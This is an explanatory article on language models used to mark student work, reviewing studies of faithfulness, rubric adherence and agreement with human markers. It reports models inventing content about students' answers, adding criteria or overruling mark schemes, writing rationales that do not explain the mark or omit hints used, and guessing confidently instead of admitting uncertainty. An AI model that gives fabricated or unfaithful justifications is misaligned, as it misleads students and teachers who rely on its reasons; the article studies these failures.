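# Why language models invent justifications and depart from the rubric when they mark student work

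## What does a language model do when it marks student work, and in what ways can it fail?

Automated marking is the scoring of student work by software. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted the mark a human would give an essay from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later programs used richer features and learned from essays that people had already marked. Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT, Claude and Gemini need no training on marked essays for each new task. A teacher gives the model written instructions and a student's text, and the model returns a mark and some reasons.

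Much of the appeal of marking with language models is that it saves time. *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* (Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 studies in fields from mathematics to the humanities. In one of them, GPT-4 marked 1,710 short answers from school pupils in about two hours, compared with eleven hours by hand. Singapore's education ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers mark geography essays, with English, history and social studies planned next (Tushara, *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, 2026).

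This kind of marking goes wrong in two main ways. The model sometimes makes things up when it gives reasons for a mark, and it sometimes bases the mark on something other than the criteria the teacher or exam board wrote down.

### What goes into the prompt

An LLM grader is a language model used to mark work, usually from a single prompt. The prompt contains the question, the student's text and a rubric, which sets out the criteria for judging the work, with marks or levels. Exam boards call their rubrics mark schemes. The prompt often also includes a reference answer, which the rubric's author supplies as correct, and sometimes a few pieces of human-marked work with their marks. The model then continues the text with a mark, a justification or both.

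*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert grader, then gives the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. In the example, the question is what mitochondria do. The reference answer says that they generate most of the cell's supply of ATP, a molecule that stores chemical energy, and the student has written that the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell. The model must pick one of five labels (correct, contradictory, partially correct, irrelevant, or outside the subject altogether) and add a brief justification.

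Other set-ups are more elaborate. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes a university course on economics and computing in which the rubric has several categories, the model selects exactly one item in each, and the points add up to the grade. Two copies of the model mark the same proof and a third picks the better result. The prompt includes an instruction, partly in capitals, that a student's proof does not have to match the sample solution. Under a template in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the model must give credit criterion by criterion, evidence from the student's response and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and it must not infer reasoning that is not on the page. For physics essays, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) added five marked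 essays to the prompt as examples of weak and strong work, spread from the 5th to the 95th percentile of human marks.

### Knowledge from training and knowledge from the prompt

Nothing in the prompt connects "powerhouse of the cell" to a sentence about ATP, so the grader has to use what the model learned about cells in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) separates it from contextual knowledge, the information in the prompt, by making the two disagree. For example, a model reads in its prompt that Paris is the capital of Italy and then has to complete a sentence about Paris. It has followed the prompt if it writes "Italy" and its weights if it writes "France". *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual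 Knowledge* (2026) calls such a case a context-memory conflict, one type of knowledge conflict.

Every grader needs parametric knowledge, which lets a model recognise a paraphrase or follow a proof that the teacher did not foresee. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that models still relied on this knowledge in tasks that called for using only the prompt.

How much a model must rely on its training when it grades depends on what the prompt supplies. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations mark answers to 24 open-ended exam questions, first with the full rubric and then with parts of it removed. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well lowered the consistency of the marks, measured by intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect), from 0.888 to 0.628,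 and raised the scores. A plausible explanation is that each model supplied its own answer when it had no official one. These results concern how consistent the marks were, not whether they were correct.

### True statements that are still hallucinations

The word "hallucination" covers two faults that should be kept separate in marking. In *FaithBench*, a test of summaries by language models, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish text that world knowledge does not support from text that does not adhere to its input. A statement can have only the second fault. If a passage states that "water has a smell", a summary stating that water is odourless is true but still a hallucination, because the task was to report the passage.

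Bao and colleagues also label an addition "benign" if the passage does not support it but it is true or sensible enough for a reader to accept. This allowance is reasonable for summaries but works badly for marking, where a student can lose a mark because of something the model added, even if it is true.

Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for text that is inconsistent with the input (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic), and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, factuality. On this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training has not hallucinated. *FaithBench* uses "extrinsic" for text that is both unsupported by the passage and untrue. For marking, the most useful definition is a wide one, in which a hallucination is any text stated as fact that is either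 false about the world or unsupported by the material in the prompt. Bang and colleagues also warn that when the input contradicts a well-known fact, a model may hallucinate by sticking to the fact and ignoring the instruction. A grader is in roughly that position when a mark scheme simplifies the science for younger students.

### One correct answer and four ways to lose the mark

In an invented example, a lower-secondary test asks "What is oxidation?" for one mark, and the mark scheme accepts "oxidation is gain of oxygen". A student who writes exactly that should get 1, but an LLM grader could arrive at 0 in four ways.

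The model could misquote the student, for example by stating that the student described oxidation as *loss* of oxygen, and give a zero on that basis. Deng and colleagues found cases of this kind. In one, a student had explained why topaz is harder than the other minerals in a scratch test, and the researchers' software garbled the answer by swapping in synonyms. The model marked the garbled answer wrong on the ground that the student had named quartz, a word that appears nowhere in the text. In another, the researchers replaced a student's whole answer with the single word "solution", and the model credited the student with correctly explaining why two cups of liquid would have the same mass. That explanation seems to have come from the reference answer. This case also shows that an invention can work in the student's favour. Neither input was natural student writing, so the cases show that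 the failure happens but not how common it is in ordinary marking.

The model could add a criterion that is not in the mark scheme. Here, it would accept that the definition is right but withhold the mark because the answer does not mention the transfer of electrons. If it writes that the mark scheme requires this, its justification also contains a hallucination about the prompt. If it only notes that the answer does not mention electrons, every sentence in the justification may be true.

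The model could overrule the mark scheme with broader chemistry, stating that oxidation is the loss of electrons, that many oxidations involve no oxygen, and that the student is therefore wrong. IUPAC's *oxidation* (1997), from the international body that standardises chemical terms, lists removal of electrons first, an increase in oxidation number second, and gain of oxygen, for organic substances, third. It notes that all oxidations meet the first two criteria and many meet the third. But school courses often start from the oxygen definition. AQA's *Chemical changes*, part of the English exam board's GCSE course for students somewhat older than those in the example, expects every student to explain oxidation as gain of oxygen and keeps the electron definition for the Higher Tier. A grader that marks a lower-tier answer by the electron definition is therefore applying the wrong standard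 for the exam, even though its chemistry is correct. It may be hard to tell this failure from an added criterion by reading a single justification. A grader that adds a criterion accepts the student's statement but requires more, while a grader that overrules the scheme rejects the statement itself.

Finally, it could apply the right criterion too harshly. It looks for gain of oxygen, finds it, quotes the student accurately and still gives 0 because so short a phrase seems weak evidence of understanding. That would be strange for a definition that matches the scheme word for word. It is much easier to imagine with an essay criterion such as "develops a clear argument", where the scheme leaves the marker to decide how clear is clear enough. (Whether models really are more severe than human markers is a matter for measurement.)

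These failures need different checks. Anyone with the student's script can catch the misquotation. Catching the added criterion or the overruling requires the mark scheme, and a reader who knows chemistry but has not read the scheme may well agree with the grader. To tell whether the grader was harsh, a reader needs to know how other markers treat similar answers.

### Comparing a model's marks with human marks

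The usual test of an LLM grader compares its marks with human marks but doesn't check its justifications, so a grader that gives the right mark for an invented reason passes. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of an AI agent marking handwritten university exams, avoids this problem by separately measuring agreement with a human expert, consistency, and the accuracy of the written feedback.

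For agreement the standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). With $N$ possible marks, *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) gives it as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of scripts to which the human gave mark $i$ and the model gave mark $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each marker kept the same overall distribution of marks but assigned them independently of the other. The weight $w_{ij}$ is proportional to the square of the gap between the two marks, so one disagreement of four marks counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one mark. The statistic is 1 when the markers agree on every script and 0 when they agree only as much as chance predicts, and it can be negative.

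Many studies instead report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. Suppose a human gives four scripts 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, because each model mark is the human mark plus two. But if the human is right, every model mark is wrong, and with a pass mark of 5 the second student passes when they should have failed.

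QWK notices the error but is lenient about it. Each gap is 2, which squares to 4, so the observed disagreement over four scripts is 16. Pairing every human mark with every model mark gives squared gaps that total 224, and dividing by four gives an expected disagreement of 56. The constant $(N-1)^2$ cancels, and QWK is $1 - 16/56$, or 0.71. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that, slightly rearranged, shows where the lost 0.29 went:

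$$\kappa \approx \frac{r}{1 + \dfrac{(s_h - s_m)^2 + (\bar{h} - \bar{m})^2}{2\,s_h s_m}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human's and the model's marks, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{m}$ are their means. In the example $r$ is 1, both variances are 5 and the means are 5 and 7, so the result is $1/1.4$, again 0.71. It is below 1 only because the means differ. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a conventional scale on which values from 0.60 up to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

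QWK can also be too strict. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) notes that it misleads when marks bunch together, which can easily happen on one-mark questions like the one on oxidation. Suppose a human and a model each give the mark to nine out of ten students, but each fails a different student. They agree on eight of the ten answers, yet QWK is −0.11. The study therefore also reports the share of marks that lie within one point of each other. That share is zero for the four scripts above.

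So a single figure for "agreement with humans" needs careful interpretation, and the published figures also vary widely. Across the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and reporting was so uneven that they declined to compute an average. Only seven of the studies used essays that tested subject knowledge, while 55 used language-learning tasks, which rarely involve a textbook definition that a grader could overrule.

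### Human markers disagree too

All these statistics take the human mark as the standard, but human marks are unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes experiments from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers marking identical exams gave marks that differed by dozens of points. It also cites a recent study in computing education in which 28 graders using the same rubric had almost no inter-rater reliability and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again.

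How consistently human examiners mark depends on the subject. *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used answers that senior examiners had already marked and that exam boards mixed, unannounced, into ordinary examiners' work. From these it estimated a candidate's chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would produce. The chance was 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Some answers have more than one legitimate mark but the boards' systems record only one, so the lower figure does not mean that half the grades were mistakes.

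Markers can disagree even more on university essays. Five experienced markers of the physics essays mentioned earlier differed by 6.84 marks on average, and their rankings of the essays barely correlated (0.054, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation). In *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law problems, the highest and lowest marks from blind reviewers of the same answer were 23.9 raw points apart on average. The model's marks averaged only 0.01 points below the reviewers' mean, but this doesn't show that it marked individual answers accurately, because generous and harsh errors can cancel out in an average.

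Noise in the human marks also limits how well any model can score. Uto treats each human mark as a true score $T$ plus random error. A typical essay benchmark compares the model with the mean $Y$ of two such marks. The reliability $\rho_Y$ of this mean is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. A model that produced $T$ exactly would reach a QWK of only about $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$ against $Y$. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, this ceiling averages 0.82, while two human markers agree with each other at 0.50. A fairly simple trained model reached 0.54 there. This is higher than the agreement between humans because the mean of two marks is less noisy than either mark alone, but it is lower than the 0.58 that Uto calculates for a model with as much error as one human marker.

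The calculation assumes that markers' errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce an error that both markers share, as Uto points out, and a high kappa does not reveal one. If two chemistry teachers and a model all insisted on electrons, they would agree perfectly about the student who wrote "gain of oxygen", and all three would be wrong by the mark scheme.

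## How often do language models invent things about a student's work?

Agreement statistics compare only the marks, so to find out how often a model invents things, someone has to read each comment next to the work it describes. Few researchers have done this on a large scale. The rates they report range from about a quarter of all sentences, for GPT-4 in a 2024 paper, to 5% of comments, for a model used in April 2026. Newer models probably invent less, but the studies define and count errors too differently to show how much less.

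### Project reports

In an early measurement, *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback that two language models wrote on 50 project reports from a graduate course in software development. The reports averaged about 700 words and described what students had built or changed and how they had tested it. One model was BART, a small model that the researchers trained further on 434 earlier reports and the instructor's comments on them. The other was GPT-4, which received a short instruction and five examples of reports with comments. Neither model was asked to give a mark.

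Two people then checked every sentence of the feedback against the report. They counted a sentence as unfaithful if it contradicted the report or if nothing in the report could confirm or refute it. By this test, 27.1% of BART's sentences and 23.5% of GPT-4's were unfaithful. BART contradicted the report in 16.0% of its sentences and made unsupported claims in 11.1%, while GPT-4 contradicted it less often (9.8%) than it made unsupported claims (13.7%).

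GPT-4 advised one student to add a table of contents to a report that already had one. In another comment, it criticized the screenshots for being small, although its input contained no images. In a third, it recommended a larger font for the code. The font in that report was small, but the input contained nothing about font sizes, so the comment was correct only by chance. Jia and colleagues count it as unfaithful, which seems right for marking, since the same guess about the next report could be wrong.

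Their definition also includes irrelevant advice, which matters less for marking. A suggestion to add mock-ups for the benefit of stakeholders, for example, may be useless to the student without being false. However, GPT-4 tended to begin by summarising the report, and Jia and colleagues point out that these accurate but unhelpful sentences may have lowered its rate.

The rate is also per sentence, and students read whole comments. The sample of GPT-4's feedback that the paper prints has four sentences. If each sentence had an independent 23.5% chance of being unfaithful, the chance of at least one in a four-sentence comment would be

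$$1 - (1 - 0.235)^4 \approx 0.66$$

or about two comments in three. Errors may well cluster in particular comments, which would lower this figure. Still, a sentence rate of 23.5% is much worse than a comment rate of 23.5%, and most later studies count comments.

### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

GPT-4 did better in a setting closer to ordinary marking, where it had the correct answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a mock exam that 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took in January 2024. It had been the real exam a year earlier. Its 38 exercises, all in German, tested knowledge, calculation, interpretation and R programming. For each exercise, an online platform sent GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) the task, the student's answer, the correct answer and the scoring guidelines, and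 GPT-4 wrote feedback for the student. The researchers kept the platform's standard prompt because they thought many teachers would do the same.

One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 feedback texts and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. A second researcher checked the flagged texts. They counted 167 faulty texts, or 7.0%. The count leaves out any error the first reader overlooked, but the broad definition of an error raises it.

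Of the 167 faulty texts, 137 were feedback on wrong answers. Students got slightly under half of the exercises right, so GPT-4 made errors in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers and under 3% of its feedback on right ones. This is probably because a model has to work out what the student did to comment on a wrong answer, whereas it can more or less restate the reference answer when the student is correct.

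The table lists the main kinds of error that Herklotz and colleagues describe.

| What went wrong | Feedback texts |
|---|---|
| Used an earlier table to assign quartiles, although the exam had introduced a new one | 34 |
| Treated a yes/no variable (children in the household) as the number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different method | 14 |
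| Rejected "0.3021 euros" because the reference answer gave 30 cents | 10 |
| Confused ordinal variables (ordered categories) with nominal ones (unordered categories) | 8 |
| Left out that Spearman's correlation is suitable for ordinal variables | 6 |
| Invented content outright | fewer than 5 |

The remaining errors included English words in German sentences and cases where GPT-4 ignored an intermediate value that the exam offered to students who were stuck.

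In one of the outright inventions, the feedback mentioned birds and fish, though the question was about a table of people who owned dogs or cats. In another, GPT-4 told a student that they had correctly responded to the survey and coordinated with the disability support services. The researchers could not tell where that sentence came from.

Herklotz and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for these few cases, which make up less than 0.2% of the feedback. The figure is many times higher if it includes every false or unsupported statement. A comment that treats a yes/no variable as a count misstates the exercise, as does one that adds a fish, but the first looks much more like ordinary marking. So a claim that hallucinations are rare in feedback may mean only that the bizarre ones are rare.

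The errors were very unevenly spread across the exam, and thirteen exercises had none. The two most common errors each came from a single exercise and together account for 64 of the 167 faulty texts. On the quartile exercise, GPT-4 made a mistake for nearly half of the students. Because the errors were so concentrated, a teacher can learn little about any particular question from the 7% average, but could probably find the worst problems by testing a few answers per question.

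### Do plausible errors do more harm?

Herklotz and colleagues think the harm depends mainly on whether the student can spot the error. A student who has written "0.3021 euros" and reads that the right answer is 30 cents will probably see that the two are practically the same. The student is annoyed and may lose a mark, but going over the reasoning again could even reinforce what they know. (A less confident student may still conclude that they were wrong.)

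A student can pick up a misconception from a fluent but misleading explanation of ordinal variables without noticing, because they don't yet understand the concept and aren't used to getting false information in a classroom. Often these explanations left out something that mattered for the course, rather than saying something flatly wrong. An instructor would have explained the point differently or said more.

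The Munich study did not test this argument, because it did not measure learning. In its end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback rather useful or very useful, which could mean that they met few errors or that they didn't notice them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics education, gives the argument some support. It cites a 2023 finding by Li and others that feedback calling a wrong answer correct is particularly harmful, because students find that error harder to detect.

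In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested how false feedback affects learning, and their results do not simply show that it makes students learn less. They randomly assigned 252 learners in an online mathematics tutoring system to four groups, which all worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, one received feedback that contained errors half of the time, one received feedback that contained errors every time, and one received no feedback. They measured learning gain as the difference between learners' scores on identical questions before and after each lesson.

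The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback always contained errors both improved significantly more than the group without feedback. Learners whose feedback always contained errors also spent more time on the tasks and were more confused than those without feedback. Learners rated their feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. Those with higher scores on the first test were better at recognising faulty feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect on learning.

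Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so engaged with it more deeply. The extra time is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment varied only the feedback, so it cannot show that learners benefited because they noticed the errors.

The finding is good evidence that faulty feedback can be better than none, at least for immediate gains in mathematics, but weaker evidence about the Munich kind of error. A learner whose feedback is always wrong has twelve chances to become suspicious, whereas at an error rate of 7% a student reads about thirteen sound comments for each faulty one and has good reason to trust the next. The group with errors in half of its feedback is the closest of the four to that situation, and it is the only feedback group without a statistically significant gain. This could be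 chance, and it does not establish that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. In assessment, unlike practice, a student who learns something by seeing through a false reason still loses the mark if the grader acted on it.

### Newer and smaller models

Error rates vary widely between models. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had ten commercial models each write 200 feedback texts on university computing assignments. Half of the submissions were real and half were synthetic imitations. The researchers counted a text as faulty if it misread or contradicted the assignment or the student's work, contradicted itself, or contradicted known facts. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, wrote faulty feedback 19.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the full-size GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models were released in 2025.

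The numbers are this low partly because the study does not clearly count a statement as an error when the input neither supports nor contradicts it. Such statements made up more than half of GPT-4's unfaithful sentences on the project reports. Another reason is that the prompt told the models not to penalise students for missing figures, which the researchers had removed from the submissions. That instruction guards against the sort of complaint about images that Jia and colleagues found.

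A bigger problem is that no person checked these 2,000 texts. The researchers used a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on human judgements, and its hallucination labels matched the human ones only 81% of the time on a test set. Labels that differ from human ones nearly one time in five cannot establish an error rate of one in 200. The gap between GPT-4.1 nano and the larger models is more believable because it is wide.

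*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports an even wider gap for replies to students' mathematics solutions. GPT-5, used as the judge, rated 96.2% of its own replies free of factual errors, such as wrong numbers or made-up details of the student's solution, but only 38.1% of GPT-4.1 nano's. GPT-5 may have rated its own replies too generously. GPT-4.1 nano's figure fell to 15.9% when the student's solution was wrong, a much more severe form of the Munich pattern. GPT-5 scored slightly better on wrong solutions than on correct ones.

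The most useful recent count is from *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, in which Rayed AlGhamdi gave Claude Opus 4.6 a detailed marking scheme and had it mark handwritten papers from an April 2026 computer graphics exam. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked 400 comments on 20 of the papers and found 13 only partly accurate and 7 inaccurate, a total of 5%.

Twelve of those 20 faulty comments were about one drawing question, which accounted for only 20 of the 400 comments. On the other questions, 8 of 380 comments were faulty, or about 2%. As in Munich, errors were more common where the student had lost marks (7.2%) than where they had full marks (2.2%).

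Some of the mistakes came from misreading the page. One student circled the correct option in a multiple-choice question, then crossed it out and circled a wrong one. Claude gave the mark for the crossed-out circle, though it handled the same kind of correction properly on another question in the same paper. Another student joined two points that the drawing task required to stay separate, and wrote "not stripes" beside the drawing as a private note. Claude relied heavily on the note and awarded full marks. Claude also misjudged students' understanding in five cases, accepting the right vocabulary, such as "smooth" and "rough", as evidence that the student could explain how the computer uses the values. All of these errors favoured the student, so students had little reason to complain.

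AlGhamdi, who had also marked the papers, coded the comments alone, so nobody else checked those judgements. On the question that asked students to evaluate competing arguments, AlGhamdi rated all 80 comments accurate, but Claude's mark exactly matched the human mark in only 47 cases. The accuracy ratings also don't show whether the stated reasons produced the marks.

### What the counts leave out

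A rate of 2% or 5% is hard to judge without knowing how human markers would do under the same check. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), a study of comments on student essays, offers a rough comparison. Its judges accepted only 88% of human-written comments as accurate and helpful, but when the researchers reviewed the 448 rejected comments, they found that many were legitimate. The judges had turned down short corrections like "comma after to", and remarks about contradictions that were visible in the full essay but not in the selected excerpt. Others, such as "same comment as earlier", deserved rejection. A checker with too little context can easily mistake a sound comment for a bad one, so the 12% rejection rate does not measure how often teachers invent things.

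A model can also have a low error rate because it avoids discussing the student's mistakes, but then its feedback doesn't help the student learn about them. The mathematics tutoring study found that SocraticLM, an open-source tutoring model, was factually correct about half of the time partly because it asked generic questions instead of discussing the student's mistake. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that university teachers pointed out conceptual errors in 15.0% of their comments, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models did so in 4.8 to 7.4%. The models mostly listed missing content and suggested general improvements.

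There seems to be no comparable human-checked count for models released in the second half of 2026. Nor is there a good current figure for school essays, or for how often a grader wrongly states that the mark scheme requires something. Models do make errors roughly like this last one. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports that models rating feedback sometimes defended their ratings with fabricated reasons, such as that the feedback was "consistent with the teacher's explanation". A reader who could check the comment only against the student's work could not catch that.

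## Do the reasons a model writes explain the mark it gave?

A justification can be accurate about the student's work and still have nothing to do with the mark. Suppose a model gives an essay 4 out of 6 and comments that it lacks a counterargument. The essay does lack one, so a check for invented content would find no problem. But if the model would also have given 4 to the same essay with a counterargument, the comment is an unfaithful rationale, meaning that it does not explain the mark. A student who adds a counterargument gains no marks, and a teacher who reviews the mark by reading the comment cannot tell what produced it.

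### Which comes first, the mark or the reasons?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and what the model has written so far. If the prompt asks for the mark first, the model has to write the mark, say a 4, before any analysis. The 4 is then part of the text the model is continuing, and the most likely continuation is a set of reasons for a 4. Most essays have something to praise and something to criticise, so the model could also have given true reasons for a 3 or a 5. The reasons it gives might still match whatever led to the 4, but they come too late to affect it.

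If a model gives its reasons before the mark, they can affect the mark. Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, tried both orders with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on eight sets of school essays. Average agreement with human marks (QWK) was 0.533 with the explanation first and 0.513 with the mark first. It was 0.529 when the model gave only a mark, so writing an explanation first barely improved agreement.

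Other results on the order of reasons and scores are mixed. *FeedEval* (2026) found that models trained to write feedback before the score marked essays less accurately than models trained to give the score first. In a fact-checking test, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that putting the justification first raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered another's from 89.5% to 88.0%. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that LLM judges normally wrote before their verdicts, most judges became less consistent, though a few of the strongest held steady or improved on hard comparisons. Writing the reasons first therefore has some effect on the result, but how much depends on the model and the task.

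The effect may be small because the model has often settled on an answer before it writes the reasons. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could predict a model's final answer to easier questions from its internal state well before the written reasoning indicated it. On harder questions, the model did need the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues altered models' internal states to change their decisions about using a software tool. When a decision flipped, the model often defended the new one in its written reasoning.

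Neither experiment involved marking, where a bad step of reasoning can change the result. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the exam board AQA, estimates which mark a grader is heading for after each step. In the paper's illustration, a grader correctly credits two points on a four-mark question, then rejects two correct phrases because their wording differs from the mark scheme. That reasoning is wrong, but it explains why the grader gives a final mark of 2.

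Reasoning can also leave out something that influenced the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and others that when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25–39% of the time.

### Why models rarely admit that they are unsure

A grader that cannot tell whether an answer meets a criterion could say so, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' usual tests discourage such admissions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects $p$ points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is better unless $p$ is zero. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune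 models to do well on such tests are likely to get models that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They propose a stated penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. The expected score from guessing becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

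which is above zero only if $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points, and it pays to guess only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

Training on human preferences may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models trained on their ratings inherit this preference.

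Both arguments concern language models in general, so applying them to marking is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable, because a prompt that requires a justification usually doesn't allow for the reply that nothing in particular decided between a 4 and a 5. A model trained to give complete-sounding answers will probably supply a reason anyway.

### Changing a label and leaving the text alone

To test whether a justification is faithful, researchers have to change something and see whether the mark and the reasons change with it. They cannot tell from reading the justification alone.

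Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to choose between two summaries of a document, and changed only the labels on the summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but false labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The judges' explanations changed considerably under false labels, even where the verdict stayed the same. In these cases, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the false label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

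The researchers then tried a stricter way of putting reasons before the score. The judge had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score from the notes alone. In one test, they padded a summary with redundant text to see whether the judge would praise it for detail. With an ordinary prompt, 30–55% of explanations did so. The locked notes reduced this to 15–26%, but telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised it to 48–70%. The list of criteria may have given the judge more headings under which to praise the padding. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect in marking.

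### Deleting the sentences that supposedly mattered

A deletion test applies more directly to marking. The researcher asks the model which sentences in the student's work decided the mark, deletes them and has the model mark the work again. If the mark stays the same, those sentences probably did not decide it.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. The task was similar to essay marking, except that it assessed teachers rather than students. Expert observers had used a rubric to rate the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. The researchers compared nine prompted LLMs with eight smaller models, such as BERT, that they had trained on the observers' ratings.

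For the trained models they found the important sentences with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among the parts of its input. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, originally a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. For sentence $i$ in a text of $n$ sentences, the value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

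where $N$ is the full set of sentences and $f(S)$ is the score when only the sentences in $S$ are present. In words, it is the average change in the score from adding the sentence, over every order in which one could add the sentences. Suppose a text gets 3 with neither of two sentences, 5 with only A, 4 with only B, and 5 with both. Adding A raises the score by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. B's value is 0.5 by the same method, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 3 to 5. The number of combinations doubles with every extra sentence, so in practice the software estimates these values.

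In a separate prompt, Bueno and colleagues gave each LLM the transcript and the score, and asked for the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. For both groups, they deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and scored the transcript again after each deletion. For six models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The table shows the average drop in score per deletion. A negative number means the score rose.

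| Model | Who or what chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | the model itself | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model itself | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |

The sentences Llama and Qwen named mattered more than random ones, while those Mistral Small named mattered only slightly more. Even for Qwen, deleting all ten named sentences lowered the score by only about 0.4 points, though ten sentences are a small part of a long transcript.

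Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP's choices of sentences are more faithful than the LLMs' own. The average change in score per deletion was nearly the same, at about 0.018 for the eight trained models and 0.017 for the nine LLMs, so the averages alone do not support this conclusion. The better evidence is that SHAP's effects were steadier and carried over between models. Deleting SHAP's sentences lowered the trained models' average scores step by step, while deleting the sentence an LLM had ranked first slightly raised the average score for five of the nine LLMs. Deleting SHAP's top sentence also often changed the LLMs' scores noticeably, but deleting the LLMs' choices had little effect on the trained models' scores.

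These averages probably hide larger effects in individual transcripts. If a teacher's poor feedback caused a low rating, deleting it should raise the score, but such rises cancel out falls when averaged across many transcripts. SHAP and the LLMs also agreed on only one or two sentences in ten, but this doesn't show that the LLMs were wrong, because SHAP and the LLMs were explaining the scores of different models.

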